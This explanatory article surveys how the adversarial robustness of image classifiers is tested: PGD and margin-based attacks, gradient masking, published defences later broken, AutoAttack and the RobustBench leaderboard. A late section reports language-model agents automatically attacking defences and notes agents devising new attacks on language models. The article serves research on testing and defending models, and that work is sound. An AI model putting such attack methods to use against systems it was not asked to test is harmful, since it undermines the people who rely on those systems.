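For another small network, trained with PGD at ε = 0.1, the figures were 90.97% and 90.26%. PGD did well at small budgets and much worse at large ones. It was also far more likely to miss an error when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the budget. Exact solvers are too slow for large photograph classifiers, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

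### Why the loss matters

PGD may not find the point with the highest loss, and even if it does, the classifier may still label that point correctly. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, while the predicted label depends on whether another class has a higher probability.

Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), gives an example with ten classes and two candidate images. For the first image, the correct class has a probability of 0.11, one rival has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each, so the label is correct but the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. For the second, the correct class has 0.49 and one rival has 0.51, so the label is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy will choose the first image and miss the misclassified one.

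The remedy is to attack the margin, one rival at a time. For each wrong class j, the attacker looks for the allowed change that makes

**(score of class j) − (score of the correct class)**

as large as possible, and then keeps the best result over all rivals. If the true maximum is positive, the attacker has an error. If it is negative, none exists within the budget. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, the paper on which that chapter of the thesis rests, turned this into an attack called BETA, for "best targeted attack". It runs a separate gradient search for each rival. The equivalence is exact, but the searches aren't, so a failed BETA attack is no more a proof than a failed PGD attack.

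They also worked out a case by hand with a linear classifier. An image has two values, starting at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, and the three classes have scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The first class is correct, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.8. The change that maximises cross-entropy raises x₂ by 0.8, which gives scores of 0.2, 0 and 0, so the label is still correct. BETA instead raises both values equally, by about 0.57. The scores become 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the image is misclassified as the third class. The cross-entropy loss is 0.97 at the first point and 0.92 at the second, so even a perfect search for the highest loss would miss the misclassification.

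How much this matters in practice depends on the network. Robey and colleagues ran BETA with 30 steps and one start on nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 networks on a public leaderboard. Its scores were within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's on all nine, and it ran about five times as fast. An established attack that also targets one rival class at a time did as well or very slightly better on each network, so BETA's results probably come from the separate targets more than from anything peculiar to BETA. BETA needs one search per rival class, which means nine searches for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet's thousand classes.

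BETA wasn't always the strongest attack. On a network trained to the end with FGSM, ten-step BETA left an accuracy of 0.04%, compared with 1.62% for 40-step PGD. On one trained to the end with PGD, PGD was stronger, leaving 39.45% compared with 40.21% for BETA. A tester who has run both should report the lower accuracy or, better, count an image as broken if either attack succeeds.

The PGD-trained network also shows robust overfitting, a common problem in adversarial training. Accuracy on attacked test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then declines as training continues. Under ten-step PGD, the best saved version of this network scored 46.74% and the last scored 39.90%, although clean accuracy fell by only half a point. Robey and colleagues attribute the decline to the attack's use of cross-entropy. When they trained with ten-step BETA instead, the best version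 scored 45.67% and the last 45.39%. This prevented nearly all of the decline but didn't beat the best PGD-trained version, and it took considerably more computation.

### The same models under stronger attacks

A robustness score means little unless you know which attack produced it. Running several attacks on the same models shows this most clearly. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* while testing A3, a small module that rescales signals inside a network. They added A3 and several earlier modules to a ResNet-18 network, trained each version on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and attacked it at ε = 8/255. One of the earlier modules, CAS, suppresses channels that seem to carry fragile features.

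| Attack | Plain network | With CAS | With A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04% | 82.45% | 84.37% |
| FGSM | 56.96% | 56.81% | 62.43% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% | 50.02% | 58.66% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 48.93% | 57.01% |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 43.40% | 47.28% |

Scores fall in every column as the attack gets stronger, but by very different amounts. Between 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, the plain network loses 3.2 points and the A3 network loses 9.7, so subtracting a fixed amount from a PGD score won't give the AutoAttack score. A3's advantage over the plain network shrinks from 9.5 points to 3.0, which means about two thirds of the improvement measured with PGD disappears. CAS scores higher than the plain network under PGD but lower under AutoAttack.

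Going from 20 to 100 steps lowered both the plain and the A3 scores by about 1.6 points, so the gap between them barely changed. Changing the loss had a much larger effect on the gap. Gonçalves and colleagues also ran 30 steps of a Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses a margin-based loss. This attack reduced the A3 network's score to 52.33%, nearly five points below the result of 100-step PGD, but was slightly weaker than 100-step PGD on the plain network. After 20 or so steps, a tester with computing time left may well learn more from trying a second loss than from running another 80 steps.

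### What the path of an attack reveals

PGD produces a series of images before its final one, and some researchers have proposed using this series to learn more about a model. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, by comparing three versions of one small network under PGD with 20 steps and three starts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
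|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD at ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD at ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For each version, Durgule recorded single PGD runs on 3,000 correctly classified images. The loss curves of the two PGD-trained networks were similar, ending at average values of 0.388 and 0.440, even though their accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 points. Durgule concluded that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness and that steps-to-failure, the number of steps before the label first changes, separates the models better. The ordinary network mostly failed at the first step. The network trained at ε = 0.1 failed at steps spread over the run, and the one trained at ε = 0.2 still classified many images correctly after all 20 steps.

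The evidence for the first conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Durgule plotted the loss curves at ε = 0.1, where the two PGD-trained networks score 72.98% and 75.26%. One would expect similar curves from networks that are about equally robust at that budget. The steps-to-failure results also come from ε = 0.1, and the accuracies imply that roughly 85% and 89% of the initially correct images survived on the two networks, a small difference. The study also covers only one dataset and one small design.

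A low cosine between successive gradients evidently doesn't mean, on its own, that a network has lost all robustness. At the first step, the cosine averaged 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2, yet the second network was at least as robust at both budgets. In FGSM training, a sudden drop in a similar measure did accompany the loss of all robustness.

Testers can also use steps-to-failure to check whether an attack ran long enough. If many images first fail in the last few steps, the attack probably stopped too early, and the tester should run it for longer before reporting a score.

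## Defences that scored well and then failed

FGSM and PGD both use the gradient to find errors. If the gradient is zero or points the wrong way, they can miss a tiny change that would make the classifier mislabel an image, and extra steps won't help. This problem, called gradient masking, explains why many defences (methods meant to make a classifier robust) scored well at first and later turned out to be nearly useless. Two teams, one in 2018 and one in 2020, re-examined a total of 22 published methods that were said to withstand white-box attacks, and at least partly defeated 20 of them.

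### How gradients mislead an attack

Suppose the margin in the PGD example is instead m(x) = 1 − 2x², and the one-number image still starts at 0 and can move anywhere between −1 and 1. The slope is −4x, which is zero at the starting point, so FGSM doesn't move the image, and PGD without a random start leaves it at 0 however many steps it takes. But the classifier is wrong wherever x is more than about 0.71 away from 0. At x = 0.8, for example, the margin is −0.28. A tester who ran only these attacks would count the image as robust.

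A random start solves this problem. From x = 0.1, steps of 0.25 lead to 0.35, 0.6 and 0.85, where the margin is about −0.45. But random starts can't help much if the gradient is useless almost everywhere, and some defences have that effect by design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguished these defences from networks that acquire misleading gradients in training, as some FGSM-trained networks do. They found three causes of useless gradients in such defences.

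Some of these defences include a step without useful derivatives. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero, and going past 0.7 changes the row abruptly. Rounding has the same effect. Athalye and colleagues got round this by running the unmodified defence to compute the scores, but calculating the gradient as if a smooth function replaced the step. If the step is a filter that barely alters the image, the tester can often calculate the gradient as if the filter did nothing.

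Randomness can also inflate a defence's score. Some defences resize the picture by a random amount or switch off random parts of the network. Each run then gives a different gradient, and a change that fools the classifier under one random setting may fail under the next. Testers can correct for this by averaging the gradient over several settings before each step of the attack.

The last cause is a long chain of computation. Some defences "clean" the image in many rounds before classifying it, so the gradient is a product of the derivatives of all the rounds. Over 100 rounds, it falls to about 0.003% of its original size if each round shrinks it by a tenth, and grows almost 14,000-fold if each round enlarges it by a tenth. Here too, an attack can succeed by using an approximate gradient that skips the chain, or by searching over different variables.

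### Nine papers from one conference

Athalye and colleagues then took every paper accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. There were nine. They attacked each method within the budget that its developers had chosen, using between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the team defeated six of those completely and one partially. For seven set-ups, spread over six of the papers, a before-and-after comparison is possible:

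| Defence | Images | Budget | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy on re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Image filtering and patching | ImageNet | ℓ2, small | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleaning in many rounds) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
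| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 is about 8/255. The new attacks did little or no better than the old ones against the last two defences, both forms of adversarial training.

The original evaluations mostly stopped where the attack became difficult. The paper on the resizing defence dismissed an attack over more random settings as "computationally impossible", and the PixelDefend paper ruled out attacking the whole system because the gradients vanished. A defence that randomly switches off internal signals was tested with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step, over many steps, brought its accuracy to 0%. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, the original results already contradicted the reported robust accuracy of 80%, because images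 built to fool a different network cut accuracy to 67%. The combination was also worse than adversarial training alone, which kept about 50%. It had been trained against an attack too weak to find most errors, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

This is strong evidence about those evaluations but weaker evidence about defences in general. The team left out two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness (to attackers who see the classifier's outputs but not its weights). Only four of the nine had complete public code, so the team rebuilt the defences, which may differ from the originals. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that the rebuilding took five times as long as the attacks. The new figures are also only upper bounds. Defense-GAN, which the team partly defeated, kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits,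 and a better attack might lower that.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive attacks

After 2018, researchers increasingly tested new defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Ready-made attacks were tuned against earlier defences and may well work badly on a new one. Carlini and colleagues therefore advised in 2019 that anyone who proposes a defence should try as hard as possible to break it once it is finished. If the developers then change the defence, they have to design the attack again.

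Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether this had solved the problem. By their count, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They took thirteen defences from three leading conferences, choosing each defence to illustrate a different idea, and published the results for all of them. For each one they read the paper and the code, listed reasons why the original test might have missed errors, and built an attack based on those reasons. All thirteen defences lost a substantial part of their reported accuracy, and most ended up no more robust than an undefended network. When the team shared its findings, the developers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the developers of the other didn't reply.

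The new attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only known techniques. Many developers had tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack. Others had chosen a loss, such as cross-entropy, that can be highest at an image the classifier still labels correctly. Complicated defences often depended on one or two components, and attacking those was enough to break the defence. When a function was hard to differentiate, an attack that used only the classifier's outputs sometimes worked better than one that used gradients.

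Testing a defence with an adaptive attack therefore gives weak assurance unless the reader knows how good the attack was. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested, but that doesn't mean every defence fails. They picked the thirteen for variety, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for comparable defences. If they had picked at random, it would have implied, with 95% confidence, that at least 79% of such defences fail. They also said that some of the underlying techniques might still improve robustness in another form.

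### Sabre: one line of test code

Masking can also come from a mistake in the test. Sabre, a defence presented at a major security conference in 2024, filters each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its developers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the result to one line of the test code, which calculated gradients as if the filter did nothing. Athalye and colleagues had used this trick on filters without useful derivatives, but Sabre's filter had them, so the trick replaced a good gradient with a poor one. Correcting that line reduced accuracy under attack to 0% on CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, accuracy fell below 5% with the original seven attack steps and to 0% with 100.

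The developers accepted that the attack worked and released a modified version, then two more. Carlini broke each of them by changing one line:

| Release | What hid the errors | Result after the one-line change |
|---|---|---|
| First | An unnecessary approximate gradient | 0% accuracy on digits and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | A rounding step whose calculated gradient pointed away from errors | Attack succeeds on every CIFAR-10 image and 21% of digits |
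| Third | Rounding to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, down from an apparent 90% |
| Fourth | Gradients that pointed the wrong way, for unknown reasons | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, down from an apparent 100% |

Only the 21% result on digits left much apparent robustness. The second release turned every pixel of a digit fully black or white, which removes most small changes. Other researchers had found in 2017 that this rounding by itself held attacks to a 13% success rate, so Sabre did worse than rounding alone. For the second release, Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 network himself because the developers hadn't yet supplied theirs.

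Sabre's developers replied to Carlini's criticism of the original paper by saying that designing attacks specifically against Sabre was outside the paper's scope. They also argued that a theoretical limit on robustness doesn't guarantee that any attack will find the errors. That is true, but it means their figure described the attacks they ran, not the classifier. They didn't confirm whether the altered images Carlini sent them for the fourth release worked.

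According to Carlini, the developers first called the rounding an essential part of the original defence and later said that the original experiments had not used it. The fourth release also gave 100% accuracy under PGD where the paper had reported 93%, so it can't have been the code behind the published results. Nobody can check a robustness figure unless it refers to one fixed version of the code and weights. However, Sabre is a single case with conspicuously odd results, and we can't tell from it how often published figures depend on such bugs.

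### Warning signs of a weak test

Carlini gave GPT-4, a language model, the checklist from the 2019 guide and pictures of the results in the Sabre paper, and the model picked out two results that were impossible or nearly so. The checklist contains patterns that would have exposed problems in real evaluations that later failed. Most of these patterns involve comparing two attacks, one of which should be stronger.

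If a one-step attack causes more errors than a many-step attack, the many-step attack is probably stuck. A many-step attack can correct its direction as it goes, so it should find at least as many errors across a whole test set. It can still do worse on single images, since small steps sometimes end in a different place from one large step. Sabre's accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under the one-step attack FGSM.

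Black-box attacks shouldn't beat white-box attacks either, because someone who knows the weights can ignore them and run the black-box attack. If the gradient-based attack does worse, its gradients are misleading. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because an average can hide a few images that only the black-box attack breaks. The simplest version of this check is to try a few hundred thousand random changes on each of a hundred images. In the one-number example, a random point between −1 and 1 causes an error 29% of the time, while FGSM and PGD starting from the original image never find an error.

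A large enough attack budget must bring accuracy down to zero unless the classifier gives every image the same label, because at ε = 1 the attacker can turn any image into any other. At ε = 0.5 the attacker can already turn every image into the same plain grey. The classifier gives that grey image one label, so it can be robust only on images of that class, which make up 10% of a set with ten equally common classes. Sabre's developers reported about 92.66% accuracy at ε = 0.5. Any figure above the limit shows that the attack missed some errors, and it has probably missed others at the smaller budgets that matter. A tester should therefore plot accuracy against ε until it reaches zero, even if attacks that large don't matter in practice.

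Accuracy under attack that rises with the attack budget, or exceeds clean accuracy, is suspicious for the reasons discussed for FGSM. On a dataset of spoken commands, Sabre had 83.57% accuracy without an attack and 95.68% under 20-step PGD. Its developers said this happened because Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise. Even if that's right, its true robust accuracy can't exceed 83.57%.

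These signs are good grounds for rejecting a score, but a test can show none of them and still be weak. Carlini and colleagues say their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and they expect that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on it.

### Agents that attack defences

Re-testing existing defences takes expert time. The 2019 guide estimated that only one paper did this for every ten that proposed new defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents could do this work. An agent here is a language model that writes code, runs it and revises it based on the results.

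Carlini, Rando and colleagues (preprint, 2025) built the benchmark by narrowing more than 600,000 papers to 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code still wouldn't run after a few hours of effort, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. The agent receives the code, the budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of those images. An attack succeeds if it pushes accuracy below half of clean accuracy, which a computer can check.

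| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models were almost equal on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences.

The remaining 63% of real defences aren't necessarily robust. In the preprint, the best agent on real code, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, got 31 of the 51 implementations to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. The agents didn't find a way round masked gradients. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that don't exist in it. Much of the gap between exercises and real defences therefore comes from old and messy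 code.

However, no agent could legitimately break every defence, because the success criterion rules out breaking a network whose true robust accuracy is more than half its clean accuracy. Adversarial training with PGD would have survived Athalye and colleagues' attacks by this measure, with 87.3% clean accuracy and 47% under attack. A success isn't conclusive either, since the benchmark's versions of some defences may be simplified or badly tuned. Its designers warn against treating any single success as a definitive break.

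These scores are also old for such a fast-moving field. The benchmark's public log of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Sonnet 3.7. The closest evidence from 2026 concerns attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that were given a library of existing white-box attacks and devised new ones that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but agents have since automated some of them. In the preprint, an agent's attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, which is cheap enough to run on any defence before publication.

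### Automatic checks for masking

Looking for masking before attacking the model takes less computation. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a testing framework that combines three measurements: the average length of the loss gradient, the gap between white-box and black-box results, and how much the gradient changes when a little noise is added to the image. The framework flags a model if at least two measurements exceed a threshold. Talluri reports that this check detected masking in 92% of 12 set-ups known to have it. Detection dropped to 67% without the gradient-length measurement and to 83% without the comparison of white-box and black-box results.

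The 92% is a weak result. Talluri chose the threshold for gradient length to reach that rate on the same 12 set-ups, so it doesn't show how well the threshold would work on new models. Even in a fair test, 11 detections out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to almost 100%. Talluri also describes the method inconsistently, replacing the noise measurement in the account of the component tests with a separate index of how far apart the classes lie inside the network.

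False alarms are another concern. On ten public CIFAR-10 networks, gradient length was the only measure to exceed its threshold, and it did so for two of them. Talluri took this as a sign of unreliable gradients and noted that both networks also had lower robust accuracy. But a network can have low robust accuracy without masked gradients. One of the two came from Wong and colleagues' work on fast training and kept 43.21% accuracy under a strong set of attacks, not far below the 46.06% that their best FGSM-trained network had kept under PGD. A network with badly masked gradients would normally lose much more accuracy under a stronger attack.

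The check could also miss rounding, the simplest form of masking. It counts long gradients as a sign of masking, but rounding makes the gradient zero. Noise doesn't change a gradient that is zero everywhere, so measuring that change wouldn't reveal the masking either. For Sabre's third release, only the gap between white-box and black-box attacks could have exceeded its threshold, and the check flags a model only if more than one measurement does.

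## Shared attack batteries and leaderboards

The developers of the defences that failed usually chose the attack, its step size and its stopping point themselves, and a bad choice could make a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed these choices by combining four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks. AutoAttack is now the usual test for comparing classifiers, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank them. The best CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has 73.71% accuracy at ε = 8/255. That figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and stronger attacks have lowered the scores of several competing networks.

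### Steps that adjust themselves

Two of the four attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. Large steps explore the allowed region quickly, while small ones get closer to a nearby maximum of the loss. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, which can cross the whole region. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since that check. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. Each move also includes momentum, which carries over a quarter of the previous move.

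The PGD example shows why halving the step size helps. Its image is a single number, x, which the classifier gets wrong between about 0.35 and 0.90. Ignoring momentum, a step of 2 moves x from 0 to the edge of the region at 1, then to −1, then back to 1. A step of 1 moves x back and forth between 1 and 0. Halving again gives a step of 0.5, which moves x from 1 to 0.5, where the classifier is wrong.

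Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD that differed in step size and momentum, using 43 networks. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. It lost mainly on networks with masked gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best. *Stop Walking in Circles!* later reported a smaller advantage, so the automatic step size probably matters less than the choice of loss.

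### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 100 doesn't change any label, but it can disable an attack that uses cross-entropy. Suppose a picture of a dog gets 7.1 for "dog", 5.6 for "wolf" and 3.1 for the next class. After the multiplication, the probability of "wolf" is below 10⁻⁶⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The probability of "dog" becomes exactly 1 and the gradient exactly 0. An ℓ∞ attack uses the sign of the gradient to choose which way to move, so it could still use a tiny gradient but not a zero one.

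One of the two Auto-PGD attacks therefore uses the difference-of-logits-ratio loss (logits are the scores before their conversion to probabilities):

**DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)**

The numerator is the margin. For the dog, the loss is −1.5/4.0 = −0.375, and multiplying every score by 100 gives −150/400, the same value. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the loss unchanged, because the formula uses only differences. The loss is positive only if the label is wrong.

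An ordinary margin loss avoids most of these problems, but extreme rescaling can still make it fail. When Croce and Hein compared it with the DLR loss, attacks using the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher on some networks and never more than 5 points lower. AutoAttack runs its targeted DLR attack against nine incorrect classes, one at a time. This covers every incorrect class on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has 999 incorrect classes, AutoAttack targets the nine with the highest scores on the original image.

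### Two attacks of a different kind

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the classifier's label. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a rival class as locally flat, moves towards it and repeats the calculation from the new point. The attack succeeds on that image if the smallest change it finds is no larger than ε. FAB also targets nine rival classes.

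The Square attack uses no gradients, so misleading gradients can't affect it. It tries random changes to square patches of the image, keeps those that bring the classifier's scores closer to a misclassification, and stops after 5,000 tries.

The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones. An image that survives to the end has gone through 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD, 900 of FAB and 5,000 tries of Square. These results from Croce and Hein show why they combined different attacks:

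| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| PGD training, digits | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| Level-set training, CIFAR-10 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

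Level-set training controls where the decision boundary lies. The resulting network had such large scores that the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work again. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the strongest signals in each layer. FAB found no errors on this network beyond those the network already made on clean images.

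### The re-test of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Of the 49 without random components, 48 scored lower than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points, including 8 by more than 30. The other scored 52.84%, slightly above the 52.81% its paper had reported using 180 restarts of PGD. For classifiers with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step. All nine results were lower than reported, seven by more than 10 points.

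Some papers had tested on only part of the test set, so chance may explain some of the smaller drops, but not drops of 30 points. The most robust networks all used some form of adversarial training, and several defences with supposedly record scores did worse than the original PGD-trained network.

Robustness proofs for two networks limit how much AutoAttack could have overestimated their robust accuracy. On handwritten digits, one network had a proved accuracy of 93.32% and scored 93.96% under AutoAttack, so the score was at most 0.64 points too high. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RobustBench lists a network with 32.24% proved accuracy and 32.64% under AutoAttack, an overestimate of at most 0.40 points. But researchers had trained both networks to be easy to prove robust, and such networks may also be unusually easy to attack properly.

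### What RobustBench accepts

A test with fixed settings can't adapt to every defence, so *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) doesn't rank classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers with random components, or classifiers that run an optimization loop for every image. These features closely match the causes of useless gradients that Athalye and colleagues found, and each usually requires a hand-made attack. Random components also change the definition of robust accuracy, because the same image can get different labels on different runs.

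Croce and colleagues accept that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, but they chose reliable scores over open entry. A defence's absence from the list is therefore not evidence against it. For instance, the restrictions exclude randomised defences, even though randomness can support proofs of robustness.

Developers who want a place on the leaderboard must publish a paper and share the network's weights, at least privately. Croce and colleagues then run AutoAttack themselves. They limit perturbations to 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10, and to 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet. A separate column gives the "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest score under AutoAttack or any other submitted attack.

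AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points, or 20 images in 10,000, after the gradient attacks finish. The k-winners-take-all network prompted this rule. Square had lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10 points, so Croce and colleagues restarted Square 30 times instead of running it once, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

### Errors at the top of the leaderboard

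RobustBench's warning can miss overestimates. MeanSparse, an operator that developers add to a trained network to remove small variations in its internal signals, raised the AutoAttack scores of three leading networks. RobustBench shows no warning for the two CIFAR-10 results. A later attack on the modified networks used Auto-PGD with approximate gradients for the operator. Athalye and colleagues had used such approximations against other defences in 2018.

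| Images and base network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The row for CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, comes from a separate RobustBench page. In all three cases the apparent gain became a small loss. The score of a defence that adds a block based on differential equations also fell, from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% once testers added images they had built to fool the underlying network.

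The scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks have barely changed. A later attack called MALT lowered the best CIFAR-100 score from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. An AutoAttack score is therefore much more trustworthy for a standard network than for one with an unusual component, even if the leaderboard's rules allow that component.

### Current records and the cost of reaching them

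The record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 73.71%, set by a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Its clean accuracy is 93.68%. The PGD-trained network of 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04% under the same test. Most of the networks near the top are larger and were adversarially trained with millions of generated images.

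The record network trained on 500 million samples, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues chose its size with a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of weights N and the number of training images D:

**L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E**

A, B, E, α and β are constants that they fitted to training runs. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and both B and E fall as the artificial images become more realistic. The formula predicted the loss well on two sets of images left out of the fitting. It implied that earlier record-setting networks were too large for the amount of training data they used. A network less than a third the size of a previous record holder, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

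The formula predicts a plateau near 90%, even with perfect artificial images and unlimited computation. Getting close to it would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record run. This count is only a rough guide, because it is a long extrapolation from one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could change it.

Bartoldson and colleagues also argue that the budget prevents a perfect score. Three members of the team recognised, on average, about 64% of the 2,629 altered images that fooled the record network. If people would recognise all the other images, human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some showed a different one. Without these images, the network's score rises to 79.49%. Three people are a very small sample,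 and the close match between human accuracy and the predicted plateau may be a coincidence. Still, the invalid images are evidence against the leaderboard's assumption that no change of 8/255 alters the true label.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises the 8/255 budget for a different reason. Simple detectors recognise almost all images that AutoAttack has altered at this budget, so these attacks would rarely succeed in practice. But AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool both it and the classifier, and the detection rates don't show how often that would work.

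The CIFAR-10 record has not changed since 2024, the year of the newest network on RobustBench as of July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). This may partly reflect fewer submissions, since researchers still use the leaderboard's test, AutoAttack. For example, *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) used AutoAttack at 8/255 to compare activation functions.

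*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports the highest ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack, 71.0%, for a network with a billion weights trained on a billion images. The best ImageNet network that Bunzel took from the leaderboard scores 62.12%, with 78.80% clean accuracy. It uses MeanSparse, so a better attack may well lower its score too.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones do. Bunzel measured the difference for all 186 robust networks on four of the leaderboards:

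| Images and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to similar ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary networks often have a different design or more training data. It is still approximate, because Bunzel found no published result for the same design for about half of the networks and used a related one. The averages also include many old networks. The CIFAR-10 record holder is 5.8 points below the best ordinary network, which reaches 99.50%, but only 1.1 points below the ordinary network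 that RobustBench lists for comparison.

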